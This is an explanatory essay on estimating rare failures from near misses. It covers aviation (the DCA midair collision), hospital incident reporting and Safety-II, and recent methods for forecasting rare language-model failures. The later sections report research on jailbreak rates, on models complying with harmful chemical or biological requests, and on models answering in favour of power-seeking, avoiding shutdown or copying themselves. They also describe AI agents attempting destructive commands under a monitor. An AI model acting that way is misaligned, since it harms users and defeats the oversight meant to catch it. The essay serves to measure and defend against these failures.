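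The FAA had a threshold for individual encounters but none for how many encounters in total should prompt action. A computer system scored each encounter by how close the aircraft were and how fast they were closing, and sent the riskiest to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, the reviewers received 874 encounters from the area around DCA and classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. But a helicopter could legally pass close to a jet if the helicopter's pilot had agreed to see and avoid the jet, so a dangerous pass could look like normal traffic. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process that could examine encounters in aggregate, but withdrew it for revision after three months.

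The FAA also had no agreed count of close encounters to base an action level on. Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates of these encounters conflicted and that no standard definition existed. The FAA does define a near midair collision as a pass within 500 feet or one that a crew member reports as a collision hazard, but its count of these relied on people to report them.

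The NTSB concluded that several data sources had shown evidence of the risk before the accident, but that organisations had not dealt with it because their access to the data and use of them were limited. It recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved in one. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off alerts in airliners. The recommendations do not commit the FAA to act when close encounters reach a particular number.

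### Setting an action level without a conversion factor

The FAA could have set an action level without knowing the conversion factor. It needed to know roughly how high the factor would have to be to make action worthwhile, and whether it could plausibly be that high. Suppose that closing Route 4 whenever planes were using runway 33 would cost $2 million a year and prevent all 26 narrow passes, and that a collision costs $1 billion. Closing the route would be worthwhile if more than about one pass in 13,000 ended in a collision.

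The 85 recorded passes are far too few to rule this out. To show with 95% confidence that the conversion factor was lower, the FAA would need about 39,000 passes without a collision, or 1,500 years of records. Being unable to rule out the risk is not enough to justify closing the route, because a regulator that acted on every risk it could not rule out would close most of the airspace. But as a starting estimate, the national collision rate implies about one collision per 29,000 narrow passes at DCA, so closing the route would be worthwhile if flights there were a little more than twice as dangerous as average. That is easy to believe, given that there were only 75 feet between the route and the approach.

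The harder problem is choosing the count that triggers action. One option is to act when a month is unusual for the airport. DCA averaged 2.2 narrow passes a month, and at that rate chance alone would produce six or more about once every 40 months, so six would be a reasonable sign that something had changed. But this method detects only changes in the rate, so it would miss a rate that had been too high for years.

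A fixed level avoids that problem. If the FAA had set it at three narrow passes in a month, DCA would probably have reached it about 15 times in the 39 months. However, after an accident it is easy to choose a level that would have given warning, and many airports that never had a collision might have reached the same level. The first response should therefore require little effort, such as a review by someone with the authority to move the route.

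The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose a company's agents attempt 500 destructive commands a month, each success costs $50,000, and stricter permissions that would prevent the attempts cost $25,000 a month. The permissions are worthwhile if more than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The company would need to see about 3,000 attempts without a loss to be confident that the success rate is lower than that. It can therefore set an action level before measuring the conversion factor, but it would have to reset the level whenever it retuned the monitor that counts the attempts.

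### Since the accident

In March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. In January 2026 it permanently restricted non-essential helicopter flights in certain areas nearby, according to the FAA's *Timeline of actions for DCA Midair Anniversary*. It has also begun using machine learning to scan incident reports for similar hazards elsewhere (FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout*).

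The search began in Las Vegas, where controllers started to direct helicopters more closely and warn pilots about nearby traffic more often. Collision-avoidance alerts then fell by 30% in three weeks, according to CTV News' *US Federal Aviation Administration finds safety concerns at Las Vegas airport*. Over such a short period, a fall from 20 alerts to 14, for example, could easily be chance. The FAA ran a longer test near Los Angeles. During 2025 it lowered the traffic pattern at Van Nuys Airport by 200 feet, then made the change permanent after early data showed fewer alerts for planes landing at nearby Burbank.

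Close passes have continued in Washington. On May 1, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other (FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*). This pass meets only the widest of the NTSB's three criteria. Only a new count under the same criteria could show whether such passes have become rarer.

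In September 2026, the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*). Two months later, a National Academies committee found that the FAA had not consistently used the safety data it had to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes worked (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

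The committee also examined one of the barriers directly. According to the helicopter chart, controllers will assign pilots an altitude, but AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that DCA's controllers assigned none over four days in November 2026. The committee had found the same failure in recordings from the night of the collision. A count of close passes would not reveal this failure on days when no airliner was near the helicopters.

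## Hospitals and Safety-II: when an averted failure counts as a success

Radar recorded the close passes near Washington's airport whether or not a pilot filed a report. Hospitals have nothing similar for most of their near misses, so they rely on staff to report them. Even a complete count would be ambiguous, because a near miss can show both that an error occurred and that someone caught it in time. *Correlation Between Self‐Efficacy and Problem‐Solving Behavioral Intentions Regarding Near Misses* describes a nursing student who picked the wrong intravenous bag because it was in the wrong place. Someone noticed before the mistake harmed the patient.

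Suppose the final check in a hospital pharmacy stops 45 wrong doses one month and 90 the next. More wrong doses are probably reaching patients if the staff have become careless, but fewer are if the check has become more thorough.

### What Safety-II would count

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the usual approach Safety-I. It defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II defines it as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so safety managers should study everyday success as well as failure.

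In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) object to measuring safety by counting failures. If one procedure in 10,000 fails, safety managers study only that one and not the 9,999 that succeed. (In hospitals the failure rate is much higher, from a few percent up to 10% of patients, depending on who counts and what they count.) They also point out that a perfectly safe hospital would have no failures to count, so its managers would struggle to show that their work had achieved anything.

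The underlying disagreement is about causes. In Hollnagel's *Health Care* (2017), a set of lecture slides, Safety-I rests on a "hypothesis of different causes": work goes well when people follow the procedures and badly when something malfunctions. Hollnagel thinks success and failure have the same source. Doctors and nurses constantly adjust their work to make up for missing time, equipment or information. This usually goes well, but occasionally several adjustments combine badly. A hospital that tried to prevent this by enforcing every rule would stop functioning, since some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force.

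Hollnagel and colleagues would therefore measure safety by the number of acceptable outcomes, and would choose events to study by frequency rather than severity. They give no formula, and the number alone would be misleading, because a hospital that admits twice as many patients will have about twice as many good outcomes. Dividing by the number of patients solves this, but a success rate of 99.99% contains the same information as a failure rate of 0.01%. Even a perfect record can be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, if 10,000 procedures are completed without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

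Safety-II adds information if the hospital separates the successes that went smoothly from those in which somebody recovered from an error. Each wrong dose that reaches the pharmacy's final check is an opportunity for recovery, so the pharmacy would log how many arrived and how many the check stopped. Stopping 90 wrong doses would be a good result if 100 had reached the check, but a terrible one if 1,000 had.

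### Leveson's criticism

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Practice in the nuclear industry and at refineries supports this objection. The NRC scores each precursor by the barriers that were still available, and API's standard has companies count how often a safety system had to act.

The white paper came out five years before this criticism, but it contains a partial reply. Hollnagel and colleagues trace Safety-I to industrial practice between about 1965 and 1985, and they mainly complain that health care copied it uncritically in the 1990s. They include Leveson's accident model, STAMP, among the more sophisticated methods, but say that it still works backwards from an accident to its causes. They also call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary, because people can handle most adverse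 events perfectly well with Safety-I. Leveson seems to be right about engineering, but that doesn't settle whether hospitals give too little attention to what goes well.

The advice to study frequent events has a more practical weakness, since these events may not cause the most deaths. American mines that followed it would have learned a lot about roof falls and very little about trucks and conveyors, which caused far more deaths.

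### How much voluntary reports miss

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three ways of finding injuries caused by medical care, using the records of 795 adult patients at three large American hospitals in October 2004. One was a chart review, in which trained staff searched each record for triggers, such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and investigated whether the patient had come to harm. Another was an automated search of discharge codes. At one hospital, a separate team examined everything known about the same patients to provide a standard for judging the three methods.

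| Method | Injuries found at three hospitals | Share of injured patients found at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 354 | 94.9% |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

(The paper gives a total of 393 injuries, which is just the sum of the three counts. Chart review probably found many of the same injuries as the other methods, so the total may count some of them twice.)

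Staff left out serious events as well as trivial ones. In the breakdown published by American Medical News (2011), chart review found 14 injuries that required life-saving treatment and four deaths, while voluntary reports included none of these. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so reporting elsewhere may have been even worse.

These figures are for injuries. Voluntary reports probably miss an even larger share of near misses, but this is hard to test in the same way because a caught error often leaves no trace in a patient's chart. Nurses interviewed for *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* saw near misses as part of the daily routine and felt no need to report them.

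In a newer study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) asked hospitals about 266 injuries to Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. The hospitals had missed 49% of them, and the answer was unclear for another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). In many cases the staff did not think the event counted as harm. TechTarget compares this with 86% missed in the inspector general's 2012 report. Some of the improvement may come from the newer study's broader question, which accepted a record in any surveillance system.

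Hospitals also fail to report some of the injuries they record. They had recorded 94 of the injuries, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to the authorities. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

When staff report only a small share of events, a slight change in how much they report can hide an improvement. If they go from reporting 5% of events to 10% while the hospital halves the true rate of events, the number of reports stays the same.

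### Do hospitals that report more have better outcomes?

England's National Reporting and Learning System received 5.9 million reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2013, and 70% of them described incidents that caused no harm. Regulators used reporting rates to judge how safe each hospital was. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tested whether this made sense. For 2011, they compared reports per 100 admissions at each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) with other information about the trust.

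| Measure | Correlation with the reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Deaths, relative to the number expected | −0.01 |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 |
| Staff say they saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

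Only the last three correlations are statistically significant. Trusts received more reports where staff felt encouraged to file them, but not significantly more where staff had seen more incidents. Howell and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

The link with staff attitudes is also weak, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the trusts' rankings. With about 150 trusts, the study could have detected a moderate link with deaths. But death rates are a crude measure of safety, and Howell and colleagues acknowledge that the one they used is only weakly related to avoidable deaths. They could therefore have missed a real connection between reporting and safety.

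The paper's abstract states that trusts with more reports had significantly fewer legal claims, but its tables show no significant relationship. Trusts with more claims did have more reports of actual harm, perhaps because staff document an incident carefully when they expect the patient to sue.

The ambiguity also appears within hospitals. Incidents reported from pharmacies were especially likely to be harmless. Howell and colleagues suggest that pharmacists are good at checking prescriptions, but they admit that pharmacies may have more near misses.

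### Why managers welcome a rising count

English acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in a single year by 2013. The hospitals cannot have become that much more dangerous, so most of the increase must have come from staff using the reporting system more. Experiences like this have taught managers to read a rising count as a sign of a better reporting culture, but it is not a sign of safer care. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* points out that there is little evidence that care has become safer, despite millions of reports.

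Research on psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without being punished, gives this reading some support. According to the review *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a team that files many reports may be discussing its mistakes openly, while a team that files few may be performing well or may be afraid to speak up. But only five of the nine studies it examined found a significant link between psychological safety and patient safety.

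Even the link between culture and reporting is hard to establish. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed operating-room nurses in China and found that those who reported near misses rated their hospital's safety climate higher. The link reversed once the analysis included closely related attitudes, such as whether nurses felt able to speak up. The researchers think these attitudes overlap too much to separate.

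The optimistic reading also makes bad news hard to recognise, because managers who attribute every rise to openness and every fall to safer care will treat any count as good news. They need a separate measurement of the detection probability. For example, a hospital could review a random sample of charts each year and check what share of the injuries its staff had reported. To reliably detect a rise in that share from 10% to 15%, the reviewers would need about 700 injuries from each year. At the rate that Classen and colleagues found, they would have to read around 1,400 charts a year, and the result would still apply only to injuries, not to near misses.

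### How people judge risk after a near miss

Managers can also misjudge a near miss even when they know all about it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants gave similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, but significantly different ones after a failure.

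Further experiments tested how near misses affect people's own decisions. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data about possible failures and gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information felt less at risk and chose riskier options.

Some of this could be rational, since the harmless outcome of a near miss is some evidence that such events are less dangerous than they seemed. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their results suggest that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability.

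Past near misses can also come from a less dangerous situation than the current one. Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, observes that every nurse has broken infection-control rules without anyone getting infected. Many nurses conclude that the rules leave room for error, which is a deadly mistake when the patient has Ebola. In the terms used for other industries, they have applied one hazard's conversion factor to a different hazard.

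Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen take more risks afterwards. Sandman reads this research as showing that near misses reassure people much more often than they alarm them.

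These findings pose a problem for Safety-II, because the participants' mistake was to treat a near miss as a success. But Dillon and Tinsley define near misses as events in which chance helped to prevent the failure. A hospital's safeguards worked if a pharmacist caught a wrong dose, but not if the patient happened to tolerate the wrong drug. A hospital that wants to learn from its successes therefore has to record what prevented the harm.

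### A proposal for more stable rates

As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, proposes a system in which staff would record whether an error reached the patient and whether a person, an alarm, the patient or chance brought it to light. This is meant to help managers tell a change in danger from a change in reporting.

The basic measure is the number of near misses per 1,000 patient-days, plotted on a control chart. The chart's upper and lower limits allow for random variation, so only a result outside them counts as a signal. More advanced hospitals would use rates based on specific exposures, such as near misses per 10,000 doses dispensed. They would also weight each near miss by how much harm it could have done, and track how many led to a lasting improvement.

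Nobody has tested the system, and its only worked example is an invented hospital. In a quarter with 50,000 patient-days, the hospital has 50 reported injuries and ten reported near misses, or 0.2 near misses per 1,000 patient-days. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, the chart would signal a change only if the next quarter had no near misses or at least 20. If the true rate doubled, the chart would fail to signal the change about half the time.

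The weighted index is even less stable. As'ad scores near misses from 1 point for minor to 5 for catastrophic, and the ten in the example add up to 19. One more catastrophic near miss would raise the index by 26%. As'ad recommends using the index only with at least several dozen near misses a quarter, far more than the ten in the example. The weights are also questionable, since few people would consider one narrowly avoided death only as serious as five narrowly avoided minor injuries.

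A more basic problem is that a control chart can show that the number of reports has changed, but not why. To find out, As'ad compares near misses with injuries and with surveys of staff attitudes. If near misses rise while injuries fall or stay level, managers should conclude that reporting and interception have improved. If both fall, they should suspect that staff have stopped reporting, although both would also fall in a hospital that had become safer.

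As'ad does recommend checking whether the injury data are complete before drawing conclusions, which is essential because the injury counts in the example also come from incident reports. The imaginary hospital reports one injury per 1,000 patient-days, while Classen and colleagues found 91. If the imaginary hospital were equally dangerous, it would be recording about 1% of its injuries. The specific measures of exposure are probably the most useful part of the proposal, because doses dispensed are much closer than patient-days to the number of opportunities for a medication error.

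### Challenges met and challenges failed

Supporters of Safety-I and Safety-II could both accept a measure based on challenges, meaning events in which a safeguard has to act. For example, a wrong dose that reaches the pharmacy's final check is a challenge, and the check succeeds only if it stops the dose.

**share failed = challenges failed ÷ (challenges met + challenges failed)**

This separates the two explanations for the pharmacy's rising count. The table shows two possibilities for the first month, assuming that 100 wrong doses reached the check in the second.

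| | Wrong doses | Stopped | Missed | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month, if staff made fewer errors then | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| First month, if the check was weaker then | 100 | 45 | 55 | 55% |
| Second month | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |

The number of near misses caught by the check doubles in both cases, but the number of wrong doses that get through rises from five to ten in one and falls from 55 to ten in the other. Someone using Safety-I can study the ten missed doses, and someone using Safety-II can study how the check stopped the other 90.

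A challenge has to count as failed even when luck prevents harm, as when a wrong dose gets past the check but the patient happens to be unharmed. This rule avoids the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley's participants made. It also means that the share of challenges that fail is an upper limit on the conversion factor, since only some of the missed doses will hurt anyone.

The failures are harder to count, because a missed dose that does no harm may never be noticed. Voluntary reports would distort the failure rate. If staff reported 10% of the stopped doses and half of the missed ones, the pharmacy would record nine successes and five failures, and the failure rate would appear to be 36% instead of 10%.

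A second pharmacist could recheck a random sample of doses, but if the pharmacy dispenses 10,000 doses a month and its check misses ten wrong ones, a sample of 1,000 would contain only one of them on average. It would be quicker to plant 200 wrong doses before the check and have somebody ready to remove any that got through. If the check missed 20 of them, the true miss rate would probably be between 7% and 15%, provided that the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones. A company with an automated monitor on its AI agents doesn't depend on staff to report the challenges the monitor meets, but it needs a similar test to find out how many the monitor misses.

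## Language models: estimating failures too rare to have been seen

A company can plant errors to find out how many failures its monitor misses, but not how often its model will produce real ones. Ordinary testing may not reveal that either. A safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models answer billions a day, so a failure that never appears in the test may still happen every day after release.

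A test that records only whether the model failed also discards information about how close it came to failing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model can therefore refuse the same request 999 times and comply the next time.

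*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this randomness to measure near misses. It defines the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a single answer to it shows a particular behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. This works even when the result is one in a billion, so the tester can measure the probability of a failure without ever seeing it happen.

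The elicitation probability measures how close a language model is to a failure, as time to collision does for cars, but it doesn't require a point of contact. An elicitation probability of 1% means that, on average, one answer in 100 will show the behaviour.

### Extending the line to larger deployments

Most queries in a test have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have much larger ones. A big deployment will probably include queries more dangerous than any in the test. To forecast how dangerous, Jones and colleagues use a form of extreme value theory, which road engineers also use to extrapolate from near-collisions to collisions. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

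**score = −log(−log *p*)**

The score rises with the probability and has no upper limit, so a forecast can never imply a probability above 1. They then take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, 1% of the queries score at least as high as the tenth highest, and 0.1% score as high as the highest. The method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, fits a straight line through these ten points:

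**log(share of queries with at least this score) = *a* × score + *b***

To forecast the most dangerous of *n* queries, the tester sets the share to 1/*n* and solves for the score, which gives −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. (The published formula has −*b* in place of +*b*, but this does not follow from the fitted line and is probably a slip.)

Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the tenth most dangerous has one in a million, and the eight ranked between them lie on the line joining the two. Then *a* is about −5.68 and *b* is about −19.5.

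| Number of queries | Score of the most dangerous | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But if users send 100,000 queries of the same kind, the one most likely to fail should fail once in 60 attempts. The chance of at least one failure among all 100,000 is higher, about 12%, because many queries that are slightly less likely to fail add to it.

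The forecast is sensitive to the most extreme queries in the test. If the line had passed through one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000 at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have fallen from one in 60 to one in 340.

The road engineers' forecasts depended heavily on the curve's shape parameter. The Gumbel-tail method in effect sets this parameter to zero, which is why the line is straight. This makes the forecasts steadier, but only if the assumption is right. Jones and colleagues justify the assumption partly by analogy with how models' prediction errors shrink as training grows, so their tests have to provide most of the support.

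### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main test covered misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions.

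The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. But a developer needs accurate estimates of tiny probabilities to know whether a failure will happen once a year or three times a day.

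In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The method correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which a deployment query produced the keyword more than half the time but no test query did.

Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned actions, including power-seeking. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as giving medical or legal advice. The model answered multiple-choice questions, 41 about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency offers the model a choice between analysing data for existing policies and writing new ones, which counts as seeking power.

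The paper gives no separate results for power-seeking. Across all three kinds of question, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average and too low 24% of the time. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed this probability above 0.5, the average error was 0.14. Forecasts of how many system prompts would push it above 0.5 were off by a factor of about 11.

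If the software always takes the more likely of two answers in these questions, the model's choice flips when an answer's probability crosses 0.5. This threshold comes from the question format, and the researchers warn that a model may behave differently in open-ended tasks.

All of these forecasts depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution, which was guaranteed in the tests because both were drawn from one pool. Real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release, but this helps only while future queries resemble past ones. The largest extrapolation tested was also only by a factor of 900, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires a factor of a million.

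### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Forecasting across queries does not help a developer estimate how often a failure occurs in one fixed setting. Structural engineers do this with a method called subset simulation. To estimate how often a bridge will collapse, an engineer might simulate 20,000 random loads and keep the 10% that bring it closest to collapse. The engineer then makes small random changes to these loads, rejecting any change that moves a load back below the 10% cut-off, until there are 20,000 new loads. The engineer keeps the worst 10% of these and repeats the process until some of the simulated bridges collapse.

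Each step has a probability of about one in ten, so a failure reached after five steps has a probability of about one in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that estimating that probability takes around 100,000 simulations, while direct sampling needs 10 million for a typical error of 10%.

The method requires a single number that ranks the cases that have not failed by how close they are to failure. For a bridge, this could be the stress on its weakest beam. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a similar method to a language model, where the rare event is a chosen token becoming the model's top choice. The model gives every token a score, so closeness to the event can be measured by the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, and the event happens when that gap closes.

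Most failures that matter have no such number. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent whose combined commands delete important data, which either happens or does not. The ideal measure would be the probability that the failure will eventually happen, given what the agent has written so far. Calculating it exactly would require adding up every possible continuation. For GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of ten tokens.

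### Learning a measure from examples

Wang and colleagues replace the missing number with one learned from examples. Their method, SCARCE, uses a neural network to turn each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases near one another. It uses cases already labelled as failures or normal to build a "ruler", a formula that scores a new case by how close its embedding is to those of the failures. Subset simulation then proceeds as usual, with this score in place of the stress on the beam.

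The first test used an image classifier that sometimes misread images of handwritten digits after small random distortions. The true failure rate, measured with a million distortions of each image, averaged 0.403% over 100 images. SCARCE's best versions gave average estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, while subset simulation with a conventional measure gave 0.96%.

The second test estimated how often users would jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, meaning get it to break its safety rules. Another model, Llama Guard, judged the answers, and an answer counted as a jailbreak if Llama Guard gave it more than an 80% probability of being unsafe. The embeddings came from Llama Guard's internal calculations. Because the ruler could not separate jailbreaks cleanly from other answers, Wang and colleagues estimated the probability of landing in a region near the known jailbreaks and then corrected it:

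**failure probability = probability of the region × precision ÷ recall**

Precision is the share of answers in the region that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that fall in the region. If one answer in 1,000 falls in the region, 60% of the answers there are jailbreaks, and the region contains 75% of all jailbreaks, the estimated jailbreak rate is 0.001 × 0.6 ÷ 0.75, or 8 in 10,000.

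The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy for rare failures. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, and the attacks succeeded often, between 5% and 25% of the time. The researchers got a low jailbreak rate by multiplying the success rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. The method also partly guarantees the agreement, because a labelled sample good enough to measure precision and recall already shows how often attacks succeed.

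The learned measure did not transfer well either. The type of measure carried over from the digits was off by 57% on jailbreaks. When the attackers switched to a different technique, the error of the best measure rose to about 42% until the researchers measured precision and recall again. SCARCE therefore removes the need for an expert to design a measure of closeness, but it still needs examples of the failure, so it cannot measure how close a model is to a failure that nobody has seen.

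The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, SCARCE's estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high. It proves no similar limit for estimates that are too low, which are more dangerous.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The tester alters the model so that it fails often, collects the failures, and gives each one a weight that corrects for the alteration:

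**weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model**

Suppose an altered model fails in 200 of 1,000 answers, and each failing answer is 200,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 200/1,000 ÷ 200,000, or one in a million. Direct sampling would need millions of answers to get the same result.

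The altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original model's failures take two forms, and the second is nine times as common as the first. The altered model produces the first form in 20% of its answers but the second in only one answer in 100,000. In 1,000 answers, the tester has a 99% chance of never seeing the second form, and the estimate is then a tenth of the true rate. If the second form does appear once, its weight is so large that the estimate becomes 90 times the true rate. Almost every estimate is therefore wrong, even though the average over many repetitions is correct.

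Yang and colleagues created the altered model by training a copy to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested this method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text. For these, they got reliable reference values for probabilities as low as one in a billion by adding up the probability that the model assigned to the token at each step, even if the token never appeared.

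For tokens with probabilities below one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true value. Each estimate needed only 128 samples after the copy was trained. The method did worse when several tokens had to appear. With training included, it was at best 11 times as efficient as direct sampling for three tokens in any order, and it was less efficient for the more common combinations. These events are well suited to checking the estimates, but none of them is a failure that anyone needs to prevent.

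Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied real programming errors in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They gave Qwen3-8B extra training in writing secure code, and the trained model then produced no insecure answers in 2,000 attempts at a typical task. By the rule of three, this shows only that its failure rate was probably below 0.15%. The model without the extra training usually produced no insecure answers in 2,000 attempts either, so telling the two apart took a few hundred thousand attempts.

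To make failures common, the researchers reversed the changes that security training had made to the model's token probabilities, and exaggerated the reversal. The altered model sometimes failed in different ways from the secure model. In one task, its failures included none of the insecure programs that the secure model wrote, and importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low. In another task, the estimate was 11 times too high.

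ALE, the paper's own method, extrapolates instead. It measures how often an altered model fails and how quickly that rate changes with the strength of the alteration, then extends the trend back to the original model. For the two tasks above, its estimates were 1.3 times and 0.9 times the directly measured rate. Of all 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, and where that assumption was wrong, its estimates were off by up to a factor of eight. Importance sampling was more accurate when the altered model reproduced the right failures. But checking whether it did requires a large sample of real failures, which importance sampling is supposed to make unnecessary.

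### Copying the answers that look dangerous

Weighted ensemble sampling does not alter the model. In the version described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), the model writes many answers at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, software groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

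Suppose 5 of 100 unfinished answers look suspicious. Together they carry 5% of the weight. The software replaces them with 50 copies that carry 0.1% each, and keeps 50 of the harmless answers at 1.9% each. If four of the copies end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 0.4%. With 100 ordinary answers, the tester would probably have seen no failures.

A poor guess about which answers look suspicious makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The best results came from grouping answers by the model's internal calculations early on, then by a classifier's score for the text so far. In one test, using the classifier's score throughout was less efficient than direct sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn nasty.

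That test measured how often a small story-writing model produced a toxic story. The reference probability, estimated from about a million stories, was 1.24 in 100,000. Averaged over 40 runs, the estimates from three of the versions that combined both kinds of grouping came within 5% of it. But a million stories at that rate contain only about 13 toxic ones, so the true probability could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the probability itself. The most efficient of these versions needed a little under half as many samples as direct sampling.

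Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with three kinds of harmful request. Their estimates were off by 14% to 26%, but the model complied in 0.25% to 3.8% of direct samples, so these failures were not very rare.

| Method | What it requires | What the researchers compared it with | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation with a learned measure (Wang and colleagues) | Labelled examples of the failure | A million distortions per image; jailbreak rates scaled down by an assumed share of attackers | About 0.4% on average for images |
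| Importance sampling (Yang and colleagues) | An altered model that fails in the same ways | Sums of the model's own token probabilities | About 1 in a billion |
| Extrapolation from an altered model (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Two versions of the model and a steady trend between them | Direct counts of insecure code | A few in 100,000 |
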